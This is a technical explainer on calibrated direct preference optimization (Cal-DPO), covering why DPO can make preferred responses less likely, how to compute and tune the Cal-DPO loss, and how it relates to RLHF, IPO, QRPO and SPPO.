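# Cal-DPO: calibrated direct preference optimization

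## Direct preference optimization and why it can make preferred answers less likely

Calibrated direct preference optimization (Cal-DPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model to fit human preferences. It modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO training widens the gap between preferred and rejected responses, as intended, but it also has the well-documented fault of often making the preferred responses less likely. In *Cal-DPO* (2024), Xiao, Yuan and colleagues proposed correcting this with a squared-error term that sets a target value for each response.

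Both methods learn from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w (w for "winner") and a rejected response y_l (l for "loser"). A human or another model decides which response is preferred. A language model gives every possible response a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). The model in training is called the policy when it is treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference policy π_ref, is used to measure how far the policy has moved.

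To get from verdicts to something a computer can optimize, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model. Each response has a hidden score, its reward r(x,y), and the probability that a judge prefers y_w to y_l depends on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, while an answer whose reward is higher by 2 has about an 88% chance. Adding 100 to both rewards leaves these probabilities unchanged, which causes most of the problems described below.

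### From RLHF to the DPO loss

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older procedure, takes two stages. Developers first fit a reward model to the preference pairs. They then train the policy to maximize

E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over responses that the policy itself generates. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over those responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part, and β is the price of parting. The problem has an exact solution:

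π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by exp(r/β), which favours high-reward responses, then divides by the partition function Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Z(x) is the sum of π_ref·exp(r/β) over all responses to the prompt. This policy is optimal because the RLHF objective equals β·log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between the policy being trained and this distribution. The objective is therefore highest when the two are identical and the divergence is zero.

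The sum in Z runs over every possible text, which puts it out of practical reach. Rafailov and colleagues got round it by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x,y) = β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x)

The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for the chosen and the rejected response. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference of their rewards, and Z cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of each verdict in terms of policies. Putting the policy in training where the optimal one stood, and maximizing the likelihood of the recorded verdicts, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

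L_DPO = −log σ(β(a − b))

Here a is the log ratio of the chosen response, log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)), and b is the log ratio of the rejected one. Their difference a − b is the margin. Multiplying a log ratio by β gives the implicit reward, which is the reward implied by the policy's own probabilities. DPO doesn't require fitting a reward model or sampling from the policy during training.

### What the cancellation costs

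Mathematically, the cancellation loses nothing. Rafailov and colleagues proved that two reward functions lead to the same optimal policy if they differ only by a constant for each prompt. Because probabilities must sum to one, data that fixed the margin between every two possible responses would also determine the probability of each. But real datasets typically have two responses per prompt, and the margin between them can stay the same while both become more or less likely.

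Suppose β = 0.1 and one policy has log ratios of +1 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one, while a second policy has −10 and −14. Both have a margin of 4 and therefore the same DPO loss of −log σ(0.4), about 0.513. But the first policy makes the chosen response 2.7 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, while the second makes it e^10, or about 22,000, times less likely.

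*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) makes this looseness precise. It changes the RLHF problem so that the penalty for leaving the reference policy covers only the responses in the dataset. Plugging the optimum of this new problem into the Bradley-Terry model yields the same DPO loss. But that optimum cuts every response in the data, including the chosen ones, to at most 1/e (about 37%) of its reference probability, provided that some response outside the data has at least as high a reward. With two responses in the data and countless others outside, this condition will nearly always hold. The DPO loss can therefore be derived equally well from RLHF or from a problem whose solution makes the chosen response less likely.

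*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) also points out that the loss approaches its minimum whenever the rejected response's probability goes to zero, whatever positive probability the chosen response has. In its example, the reference policy gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. The chosen log ratio can then rise by at most log 2.5, or 0.92, whereas the rejected one can fall without limit. This asymmetry cannot fully explain why preferred answers become less likely, because a response of a few hundred tokens starts from a log-probability of −100 or lower and has plenty of room to rise.

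DPO has a related weakness because its margin is relative to the reference policy. If that policy favours the rejected response by a factor of e^6, a margin of 4 still leaves the rejected response about seven times as likely as the chosen one. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes DPO as optimizing an advantage over the reference policy instead of agreement with human preferences. By the paper's own formulas, though, the RLHF optimum can also favour the rejected response when β is large.

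### Why training takes the downward path

A loss that permits a fall in the chosen response does not yet explain one. The explanation lies in the fact that both responses depend on the same parameters. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, give the clearest account of it. Write z_w and z_l for the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response. Let s_w be the gradient of z_w, the direction in parameter space that raises the chosen log-probability fastest, and let s_l be the same for the rejected one. A training step moves the parameters along d_w·s_w − d_l·s_l. The two numbers d_w and d_l come from the loss (formally, d_w = −∂L/∂z_w and d_l = ∂L/∂z_l) and set how hard it pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. With very small steps, the log-probabilities then change at these rates:

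rate of z_w = d_w·‖s_w‖² − d_l·⟨s_w, s_l⟩

rate of z_l = d_w·⟨s_w, s_l⟩ − d_l·‖s_l‖²

‖s_w‖ is the length of the gradient s_w, and ⟨s_w, s_l⟩ is the inner product, which is large when the two gradients are long and point the same way. In the upper line, the first term is the direct increase in the chosen response's probability. The second term counteracts that increase, because lowering the rejected response's probability changes parameters that the chosen response also depends on.

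For DPO the two weights are always equal, d_w = d_l = β·σ(−β(a − b)). Because this common factor is positive, the chosen response becomes less likely exactly when ⟨s_w, s_l⟩ is greater than ‖s_w‖².

Suppose, for illustration, that the chosen gradient has length 2, the rejected one has length 3, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. The inner product is 2 × 3 × 0.8 = 4.8, while ‖s_w‖² = 4. With d for the common weight, the chosen log-probability changes at the rate (4 − 4.8)d = −0.8d and the rejected one at (4.8 − 9)d = −4.2d. The margin grows at the rate 3.4d, so the loss falls even though the chosen response becomes less likely. For this one pair, changing β alters the speed of these changes but not their direction. If the ratio of the weights, d_w/d_l, were between 1.2 and 1.875 instead of 1, the chosen log-probability would not fall and the rejected one would not rise.

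Chen and colleagues found that the cosine between the chosen and rejected gradients is typically positive in models from Pythia-410M to Mistral-7B. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, had earlier derived the same condition for DPO under the name of gradient entanglement. The chosen response can become less likely only if the rejected gradient is longer than the chosen one, and they observed that it often is. They also showed, in simplified models, that the inner product grows with the number of tokens the two responses share. If the chosen gradient is longer, both responses can become more likely, which Yuan and colleagues also saw when training on summaries of Reddit posts. The theory covers tiny steps on one pair, so it predicts the direction of a drift better than its size, and Chen and colleagues use it that way.

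A direct test on real data supports the role of similarity. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) summed the model's internal vectors over the tokens of each response. They scored each pair by taking the inner product of the two sums and subtracting the squared length of the chosen response's sum. This is the same comparison as in the formula above, with internal vectors in place of gradients. They then ran DPO on sets of 512 pairs with low, medium and high scores from UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset. The chosen responses' probability fell more in sets with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring sets. Textual similarity measured by edit distance, which Pal and colleagues (2024) had suggested when they first studied the problem, did not predict these changes.

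Similar pairs may not be the only cause. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also lists limited model capacity, interference between training examples and the effect of earlier fine-tuning. *From r to Q* (2024) explains the effect of earlier fine-tuning. Developers often make the reference policy by fine-tuning on the chosen responses, so those responses resemble samples from it. Over such samples, the average log ratio is the negative of a KL divergence, which is never positive, so on average the chosen responses can only become less likely. Still, Razin and colleagues observed the drop with a single prompt, one-token responses and models that had skipped this fine-tuning, so none of these further causes is necessary.

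DPO can make the best response less likely even at the exact minimum of its loss, so the path that training follows is not the only cause. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses and a policy that has a single parameter. Most of the comparisons in the data are between the second-best and worst responses, and the policy can fit them only by lowering the probability of the best one. The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can represent any distribution, which no real model can do.

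### Where the lost probability goes

Probabilities sum to one, so any probability that a preference pair loses in total goes to responses outside the pair. RLHF samples such responses from the policy during training and applies the reward and the KL penalty to them, but DPO's loss has no term for them.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured how log-probabilities changed in Pythia-410M, a small open model, after DPO on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. The log-probability of chosen responses fell by 11.90 and that of rejected responses by 26.35, so the margin between them grew by 14.45. Unrelated responses fell by 27.55, while the output that was already most likely rose by 5.85. The softmax, the function that turns a model's scores for the next token into probabilities, explains this pattern. A gradient step that lowers one token raises the score of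 every other token in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely token gains most. If the lowered token was already improbable, the most likely token gets nearly all the benefit and the less likely alternatives lose probability. Researchers call this the squeezing effect.

Whether a fall in the preferred answer's probability does harm depends on which answers become more likely instead. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" on a single prompt, the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 in the worst case, but variants such as a lower-case "yes" took its place. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" removes much of what the two words have in common, and the remaining direction can favour a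 word with the opposite meaning. The same thing happened at a larger scale when they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts in the training data, and the model's refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

### Mathematics, and when a fall is harmless

Mathematics combines the worst of these conditions. The chosen response is often a correct solution, and few other responses are correct, so most of the responses that could gain the probability it loses are wrong. A request for a poem or a holiday plan has many good responses, so making one less likely matters little. The two responses in a mathematical pair are also unusually similar. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that correct and incorrect solutions share many tokens, so heavily suppressing the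 incorrect one also makes the correct one less likely. Finally, a correct solution is always preferred to an incorrect one, and under the Bradley-Terry model a preference that always holds implies an infinite difference in reward. Fitting that difference drives the rejected response's probability to zero however large β is.

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found that plain DPO made the chosen solutions less likely on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model solved 61.8% of the test problems. Adding a term that rewards the likelihood of the chosen solution reversed the decline and raised the score to 73.1%. Pal and colleagues proposed another early remedy, DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty whenever the chosen log ratio drops below zero. However, Cho and colleagues showed that its loss, too, can reach its minimum through the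 rejected response alone.

Keeping the chosen response likely does not always improve results, even in mathematics. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), the same kind of likelihood term raised the chosen log-probability from −166 to −126, but the model's accuracy got worse. The term helped only when the starting model had substantially underfitted its earlier training. Shi, Land and Locatelli (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that a slightly lower likelihood tends to make outputs more varied and improve results on unfamiliar prompts. Razin and colleagues report alarming cases, but they think the fall in likelihood may often be benign in general instruction-following, where DPO has a good record. Anyone who sees the chosen log ratio fall during training therefore needs a second measurement,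 such as accuracy on held-out problems or a reading of the model's current outputs, before concluding that the model has been damaged.

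## Computing the Cal-DPO loss and choosing its scale

DPO's loss depends only on the margin, so the chosen and rejected log ratios can fall together at no cost. Cal-DPO attaches a cost by giving each log ratio its own value to aim for. Xiao and colleagues call a policy calibrated if every prompt and response in the data satisfies

log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = r(x,y)/β

where r is the true reward behind the preferences. (In most of machine learning, "calibration" means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, which is a different matter.) The equation is the RLHF solution with the partition function Z left out.

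To bring the policy closer to this state, Cal-DPO adds the squared error (log ratio − r/β)² for each response. Most preference datasets record only which response won, not how good either one was. For such data Xiao and colleagues set the reward to +1/2 for the chosen response and −1/2 for the rejected one. The full loss for one pair is then

L_Cal-DPO = −log σ(a − b) + (a − 1/(2β))² + (b + 1/(2β))²

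The preference term, −log σ(a − b), is DPO's loss without β. The two squares make up the calibration term, which pulls a towards +1/(2β) and b towards −1/(2β). β appears only in these targets.

The stand-in rewards give every pair the same targets, whether it contains a correct proof and a wrong one or two poems of nearly equal merit. With scored rewards, pairs with a larger gap in score get targets that are further apart. The UltraFeedback dataset, for example, includes a GPT-4 score for every response.

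With scores, however, the zero point matters, because adding a constant to both rewards shifts both targets. At β = 0.1, raw scores of 8 and 6 would give targets of +80 and +60, and the loss would push the model to make both responses far more likely. Subtracting the pair's average score first gives targets of +10 and −10.

### From log-probabilities to the loss

For each pair, run the policy and the reference policy on the prompt followed by each response. Add up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, leaving out those of the prompt. The rest is arithmetic:

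```
# each logp is a sum over the tokens of one response
a = policy_chosen_logp - ref_chosen_logp
b = policy_rejected_logp - ref_rejected_logp
target = 1 / (2 * beta)

preference  = -log_sigmoid(a - b)
calibration = (a - target)**2 + (b + target)**2
loss = mean(preference + calibration)   # over the batch
```

Only the policy's log-probabilities carry gradients. Log-probabilities must be summed over tokens, because averaging them would shrink the log ratios a hundredfold or more while leaving the targets unchanged. The sums also need 32-bit precision, because the 16-bit format bfloat16 can represent only every second whole number between 256 and 512, which is too coarse for a target of 5.

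The loss before the first update is a simple check for bugs. The policy still equals the reference policy, so a and b are both zero and the loss should be log 2 + 1/(2β²), which is 50.7 at β = 0.1 and 500,000.7 at β = 0.001.

Xiao and colleagues' PyTorch-style function follows the same steps and adds only the calibration term to their DPO code. It passes the targets to PyTorch's mse_loss as plain numbers, but mse_loss expects tensors, so the code needs a small change before it runs.

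The *DPO Trainer* documentation for TRL, Hugging Face's widely used library for this kind of training, does not list a Cal-DPO loss as of August 2026. One way to add it is to write a subclass of DPOTrainer and override its compute_loss method, as Hugging Face's *Training customization* guide recommends. The guide's worked example, a hinge loss, already computes the four summed log-probabilities, so only its last two lines need replacing. The example returns only the loss, so it is worth adding lines that record the averages of a and b.

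The other way needs no new code. The trainer can add several losses with chosen weights, and its "sppo_hard" option pushes the implicit rewards towards +1/2 and −1/2, as the calibration term does. Combining it with the standard "sigmoid" loss approximates Cal-DPO, except that "sigmoid" multiplies the margin by β. The starting value of the loss shows whether the squared errors are on the right scale.

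### Two pairs that DPO cannot tell apart

Cal-DPO assigns different losses to the earlier pairs of log ratios, (+1, −3) and (−10, −14), which have the same DPO loss. At β = 0.1, the targets are +5 and −5. The preference term is 0.018 for both pairs, but the calibration term is 4² + 2² = 20 for the first and 15² + 9² = 306 for the second. The Cal-DPO loss is therefore much lower for the policy that kept the chosen response likely.

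The derivatives give the strength of the push on each response. In the notation used earlier for DPO, d_w pushes the chosen response up and d_l pushes the rejected one down:

d_w = σ(b − a) + 1/β − 2a

d_l = σ(b − a) + 1/β + 2b

| Pair (a, b) | β | Calibration term | d_w (chosen, up) | d_l (rejected, down) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, −3) | 0.1 | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| (−10, −14) | 0.1 | 306 | 30 | −18 |
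| (+1, −3) | 0.001 | 496,010 | 998 | 994 |
| (−10, −14) | 0.001 | 496,296 | 1,020 | 972 |

The negative entry means that the loss pushes the rejected response back up. At β = 0.1, that response's log ratio of −14 is already below its target of −5, so the loss pushes both responses in the pair up, with a strength of 30 for the chosen one and 18 for the rejected one. At β = 0.001, the target for the rejected response is −500, so the loss still pushes it down, almost as hard as it pushes the chosen one up.

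### The first step is the same as DPO's

At the start of training, a = b = 0, so both of Cal-DPO's pushes equal 1/2 + 1/β and both of DPO's equal β/2. These pushes are the same for every pair in the batch, so the gradients of the two losses point in the same direction and differ only in length. If DPO's first step makes the chosen responses less likely, Cal-DPO's first step does too.

Afterwards, DPO's ratio d_w/d_l stays at 1, but Cal-DPO's grows as the log ratios change, because d_w rises when a falls, and d_l falls when b falls. If the gradients in the earlier example of overlapping gradients stayed fixed, the ratio would rise towards about 1.65, which is within the range (1.2 to 1.875) where both responses move in the intended directions.

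How long this takes depends on β. By the same calculation, the chosen log ratio first falls by less than 0.1 when β = 0.1. When β = 0.001, it first falls by about 8, and it starts to rise only after the rejected log ratio has fallen by about 77. Xiao and colleagues write that the targets ensure that a chosen response is more likely than under the reference policy. That is true at the minimum of the loss for a single pair, but the chosen log ratio can stay below zero for a while during training.

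### Choosing β

Xiao and colleagues searched β over 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.1. They say β is typically small and report using 0.001 in their experiments. Small values usually gave better results across four tasks, and they attribute the poor results of large values to the policy staying too close to the reference.

At β = 0.001 the targets are +500 and −500, and the upper one is usually impossible to reach. Suppose the reference policy gives a 200-token response an average log-probability of −1 per token, for a total of −200. No probability can exceed 1, so the log ratio cannot exceed 200, and even at that limit the response would still get an upward push of 600. Reaching the limit would also badly damage the policy, which would then always give this same response to the prompt.

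Real responses are not much longer. Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-full* was trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model as Cal-DPO's main benchmark tests. The rewards and log-probabilities logged in its model card imply that β was 0.01 and that the reference policy gave the chosen responses an average log-probability of about −284. The same calculation gives about −250 for Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*, which trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The average response in this dataset therefore cannot reach a target of +500, though the longest ones could. Even +250, the target at β = 0.002, would require the policy to nearly memorize the text.

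Expanding the squares shows what an unreachable target does:

(a − 1/(2β))² + (b + 1/(2β))² = −(a − b)/β + a² + b² + 1/(2β²)

The last part is a constant, so it doesn't affect training. The rest is a reward for the margin, with a constant slope of 1/β, and a penalty of a² + b² for moving either log ratio away from zero. A smaller β makes the reward steeper without changing the penalty. So β still controls how close the policy stays to the reference, as in RLHF, but here the penalty applies only to the responses in the data.

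The formula also shows that the preference term contributes little. Its slope never exceeds 1. At the start of training, it supplies 0.5 of a total slope of 10.5 at β = 0.1, and 0.5 of 1,000.5 at β = 0.001. The calibration term supplies nearly all of the slope, even though Cal-DPO presents it as a correction to DPO.

This suggests that Cal-DPO's gains at small β may come more from a gradient on the margin that stays large than from holding the chosen response at a set value. DPO's gradient shrinks as a pair is learned. At β = 0.1, it drops from 0.05 at a margin of zero to 0.0007 at a margin of 50. At the same margin, with a = 0 and b = −50, Cal-DPO at β = 0.001 still has gradients of size 1,000 on the chosen response and 900 on the rejected one. So pairs that would barely affect DPO training still strongly affect Cal-DPO training.

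That is an inference from the formula, and the penalty is not always negligible. In the full fine-tuning run that Hugging Face documents, DPO took the average log ratios to about −105 for chosen responses and −199 for rejected ones. At that point, Cal-DPO with β = 0.001 would push the chosen log ratio up with a gradient of 1,210 and the rejected one down with a gradient of 602. The push on the chosen response is about twice as large, which is a strong correction in its favour.

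An ablation could separate the two effects by replacing the calibration term with −(a − b)/β, which drops a² + b², and retuning the learning rate. If the scores held up, the steady push would be the source of the gain. If they fell and the chosen log ratio sank, the source would be the penalty. DPO at β = 0.001 would be nearly the same test without a new loss, because its push weakens by only a tenth by the time the margin reaches 200. The ablations that Xiao and colleagues published vary β and add the calibration term to other losses, so they don't separate the two effects.

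Reproducing the published results calls for values near 0.001. Values of 0.01 or 0.1 make more sense for keeping the chosen response near a known level, since most responses of a paragraph or more can reach the corresponding targets of 50 or 5. Very short answers can't reach the target at any of these settings. For example, an answer that starts with a probability of 0.1 can gain at most 2.3 in log-probability.

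### Is there really nothing extra to tune?

Xiao and colleagues say that Cal-DPO needs no additional hyperparameters, and its loss does take a single number, as DPO's does. But that number plays a different role in Cal-DPO, so a value that worked for DPO doesn't indicate which value to use. Xiao and colleagues tried five values in their own search.

The loss also involves choices that don't appear as parameters in its formula. The size of the stand-in rewards is harmless to fix, because doubling them has the same effect as halving β. The weight of the calibration term relative to the preference term is set to 1. At small β this choice matters little too, because the preference term is so weak that changing the weight mostly rescales the whole loss. The symmetry of the targets matters more. Nothing in the preference data implies that a chosen response should gain exactly as much as a rejected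 one loses, and targets of +5 and −20 would express the same preference.

### Training settings and the curves to watch

The published runs used batches of 128 pairs and the RMSprop optimizer, with a learning rate that rose linearly from zero to 5 × 10⁻⁶ over the first 150 steps. This warm-up covers about 30% of one pass through UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts. The peak rate is ten times that of the full DPO run described above. Training ran in bfloat16 on four Nvidia A100 GPUs.

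At the start of training, Cal-DPO's gradient at β = 0.001 is about 20,000 times as long as DPO's at β = 0.1. RMSprop largely cancels this factor because it divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size, and Adam behaves similarly. Plain gradient descent does not cancel it and would need a far smaller learning rate. Gradient clipping shortens any gradient above a set length, and a threshold suited to DPO will probably shorten Cal-DPO's gradient at every step. TRL logs the gradient's length before clipping, so this problem is easy to spot.

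The most informative curves are the averages of a and b, on both training and held-out pairs. TRL's standard DPO trainer multiplies them by β and logs them as rewards/chosen and rewards/rejected. On that scale the targets are always +0.5 and −0.5, and at β = 0.001 a log ratio of 50 appears as only 0.05. Dividing the logged values by β makes runs with different β comparable.

Hugging Face documents a DPO run on added weights that shows the failure Cal-DPO is meant to prevent. The chosen log ratio was +4.5 after 100 steps, fell to −23 by step 200 and ended near −86. The failure was not visible in the held-out loss, which improved from 0.68 to 0.55, or in the share of pairs ranked correctly, which rose from 70% to 74%.

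In a Cal-DPO run, a brief early dip in a is expected at small β. If a keeps falling after the warm-up, the penalty is too weak to reverse the decline, and a larger β is the obvious thing to try. If a and b rise together, the policy is probably learning what the two responses share, such as their format, faster than what distinguishes them. If the policy is memorizing, the chosen log-probability climbs towards zero on the training pairs but stalls or falls on held-out pairs. This risk is greatest at β = 0.001, where the policy never reaches the target and the loss keeps pushing towards it. These problems are hard to see in the loss curve because the loss includes a constant of 500,000, which is far larger than the changes that matter. The decision to stop training should therefore be based on held-out task accuracy.

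## How Cal-DPO relates to RLHF, IPO and NCA

Xiao and colleagues present Cal-DPO as an offline alternative to RLHF, and claim that DPO, RLHF and Cal-DPO all converge to the same policy given enough data and a large enough model. This is wrong in general for Cal-DPO because its targets leave out the partition function Z, and the two theorems behind the claim don't fix this. Cal-DPO's loss is more similar to those of IPO and another method, SPPO, and comparing it with them explains its behaviour better than comparing it with RLHF.

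### The missing partition function

The RLHF optimum gives each response a log ratio of r/β − log Z, while Cal-DPO trains it toward r/β, so the two agree only when Z = 1. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt changes Z but not the optimal policy, so the right constant can always make Z equal 1. But that constant differs from prompt to prompt, and Cal-DPO uses the same stand-in rewards of +1/2 and −1/2 for every prompt.

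Suppose that the reference policy puts half of its probability on good responses with reward +1/2 and half on bad ones with reward −1/2, and that β = 0.1. Then log Z is 4.31, and the RLHF optimum has log ratios of +0.69 and −9.31, not +5 and −5. The good responses already have half the probability, so their share can at most double, which corresponds to a log ratio of 0.69. Xiao and colleagues also define their loss as an average over all the reference policy's responses. In this example, minimizing that version gives log ratios of about +0.69 and −5.02, which leaves the bad responses about 73 times as likely as under the RLHF optimum.

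The upper target is plausible only when the reference policy rarely produces a response as good as the chosen one. Let p be the total probability that the reference policy gives to responses at least that good. Then Z is at least p·exp(r/β), so the optimal log ratio of the chosen response is at most −log p. A target of +5 therefore makes sense only if the reference policy produces such a response less than about once in 150 attempts, which may be true for a hard mathematics problem. At β = 0.001, the target of +500 would require less than one success in 10^217 attempts, and no real prompt comes close to that.

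*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO; Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) keeps the squared error but puts log Z back into the target. Z is the reference policy's average of exp(r/β), so it depends only on how that policy's rewards are distributed. Estimating Z from samples is infeasible at small β because rare high rewards dominate the average. For normally distributed rewards and β = 0.1, Matrenok and colleagues estimate that about 10^40 samples are required.

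They avoid this by replacing each reward with its quantile q, the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. With continuous rewards, quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original scores, so Z = β(e^(1/β) − 1) for every prompt. At β = 0.1, the targets run from −7.7 for the worst response to +2.3 for the best, and only a response that beats about 77% of the reference policy's output has a positive target. At β = 0.001, the best response's target is still only +6.9, although quantiles span one unit of reward, the same as the gap between +1/2 and −1/2.

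QRPO needs more than preference pairs. It requires several sampled responses for each prompt and a reward model or test suite to score them. Pairs alone also don't show whether both responses are better than what the model currently writes. When both are better, QRPO can make both more likely, while Cal-DPO with stand-in rewards still trains the model to make the rejected one less likely.

### What the two theorems establish

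Both theorems use two versions of the KL divergence between the policy π and the RLHF optimum π*. The forward version, KL(π* ‖ π), averages over responses from the optimum and is large when the policy gives some of them very low probability. The reverse version, KL(π ‖ π*), averages over the policy's own responses and is large when the policy produces responses that are very unlikely under the optimum. RLHF minimizes the reverse version.

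Theorem 1 concerns the preference term averaged over all responses, which equals the loss of reward-weighted maximum likelihood up to a constant. That loss trains a model to imitate responses in proportion to exp(r/β), and so minimizes the forward divergence. Because the two losses differ only by a constant, they have the same gradient. Xiao and colleagues nevertheless say that the preference term has a "negative gradient" that pushes against bad responses, and that maximum likelihood lacks it. The extra term in their formula is the average of ∇log π over the policy's own responses, which is always zero because probabilities sum to one.

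The theorem's two conclusions hold for different losses. The loss for a single pair, −log σ(a − b), pushes against rejected responses, but so does DPO. The link to maximum likelihood does not hold for this loss, which can fall while both responses become less likely.

Theorem 2 makes the more ambitious claim that the reverse divergence is at most the preference term plus the calibration term, again averaged over all responses. If so, lowering Cal-DPO's loss would lower an upper bound on the policy's distance from the RLHF optimum. The proof first derives a valid bound, which is the forward divergence plus a quarter of the squared errors summed over all responses with equal weight. Xiao and colleagues then replace this sum with an average weighted by the reference policy's probabilities, which can be close to zero for responses the policy gets wrong.

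A case with two responses breaks the bound. Let both rewards be zero and let the reference policy be (0.9999, 0.0001), which is then also the RLHF optimum. A policy of (0.5, 0.5) has a reverse divergence of 3.91. The forward divergence is 0.69 and the weighted squared error is 0.49, so the stated ceiling is only 1.18. The unweighted version gives about 19 and holds. (The theorem also drops a constant from the preference term, which can make the ceiling negative, but constants do not affect training.)

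The bound thus fails when the policy moves towards responses that the reference policy rarely gives, which is the drift it would have to rule out. Restoring the equal weights corrects the bound but is impractical, because the sum then runs over every possible text. The corrected bound also holds if any constant is added to the rewards, so it gives no reason to prefer targets without Z.

### IPO inside the calibration term

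Identity preference optimization (IPO) addresses a weakness of DPO already seen with mathematical pairs, where β loses its effect if one response always wins. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, traced this to the log-odds that DPO and RLHF use to express preferences, which have no upper limit. Small datasets make the problem worse. If judges prefer one answer 80% of the time but the data contain only a single verdict in its favor, the observed rate is 100%.

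IPO maximizes the probability of winning itself, which cannot exceed 1, minus the usual KL penalty. At its optimum, the margin between two responses is the difference between their win rates divided by β. To learn from single verdicts, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues count each pair in both orders, with a target of 1/β in one and zero in the other. Averaging the two squared errors gives, up to a constant,

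L_IPO = (a − b − 1/(2β))²

Unlike DPO's loss, IPO's loss rises again once the margin passes its target. In a small experiment with three possible responses and one preference judgment for each pair, DPO moved all probability to the response that won both its comparisons at every β, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when β was large.

IPO still controls only the margin. Chen and colleagues show that it always pushes equally on the chosen and rejected responses, so the chosen response's probability can fall just as it does under DPO. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example where the data cover two of three possible responses and infinitely many policies minimize the loss. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that a policy can minimize IPO's loss and still have an unbounded KL divergence from the reference policy.

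Cal-DPO's calibration term contains IPO's loss. For any two numbers, u² + v² = ½(u − v)² + ½(u + v)². Setting u = a − 1/(2β) and v = b + 1/(2β) gives

calibration term = ½(a − b − 1/β)² + ½(a + b)²

The square with a − b is half of IPO's loss with twice the margin, and doubling the margin is the same as halving β. The square with a + b pulls the average of the two log ratios towards zero, and IPO has no such term. For the earlier pairs of log ratios at β = 0.1, the calibration term of 20 for (+1, −3) splits into 18 and 2, and the 306 for (−10, −14) splits into 18 and 288. Both pairs have the same a − b, so their calibration terms differ only because their averages differ.

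When β is small, the preference term contributes almost nothing, so Cal-DPO is close to IPO plus a term for the level. Comparing Cal-DPO with IPO trained at half of Cal-DPO's β, with the learning rate tuned for each, would show what fixing the level adds.

The calibration term's larger margin lets it correct stronger misrankings by the reference policy. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a policy with zero IPO loss still ranks a pair wrongly if the reference policy favoured the rejected response by more than a factor of e^(1/(2β)). For the calibration term, the limit is e^(1/β). At β = 0.1, the limit is about 150 for IPO and about 22,000 for the calibration term.

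But fixing the level of a pair's log-probabilities does not determine how the remaining probability is distributed among other responses. A response that starts with a log-probability of −200 and gains 5 still has a probability of only e^(−195). Nearly all the probability therefore belongs to responses outside the pair, and Cal-DPO's loss, like DPO's, has no term for them.

Xiao and colleagues also add the calibration term to IPO and to SLiC, a method with the hinge loss max(0, 1 − β(a − b)). The two terms of Cal-SLiC are consistent with each other, because the hinge reaches zero at a margin of 1/β, where the calibration term has its minimum. At the start of training with β = 0.001, the hinge's gradient on each log ratio has a magnitude of 0.001, compared with 1,000 for the calibration term, so Cal-SLiC and Cal-DPO are almost the same loss at that setting.

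Cal-IPO combines two terms with different target margins, 1/(2β) for IPO and 1/β for calibration. Their sum is lowest at a margin of 2/(3β), with log ratios of +1/(3β) and −1/(3β), so even a perfectly trained Cal-IPO policy falls a third short of the calibration targets.

### SPPO uses the same squared error

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (SPPO), give a loss for one pair with a definite winner. With their step size η written as 1/β, it is

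L_SPPO = (a − 1/(2β))² + (b + 1/(2β))²

This is exactly Cal-DPO's calibration term. Wu and colleagues also justify it the same way, arguing that a loss on the gap alone does not guarantee that the winner becomes more likely. Their paper dates from May 2024, and Cal-DPO appeared at NeurIPS that December. Xiao and colleagues do not cite SPPO, so they may have found the term independently.

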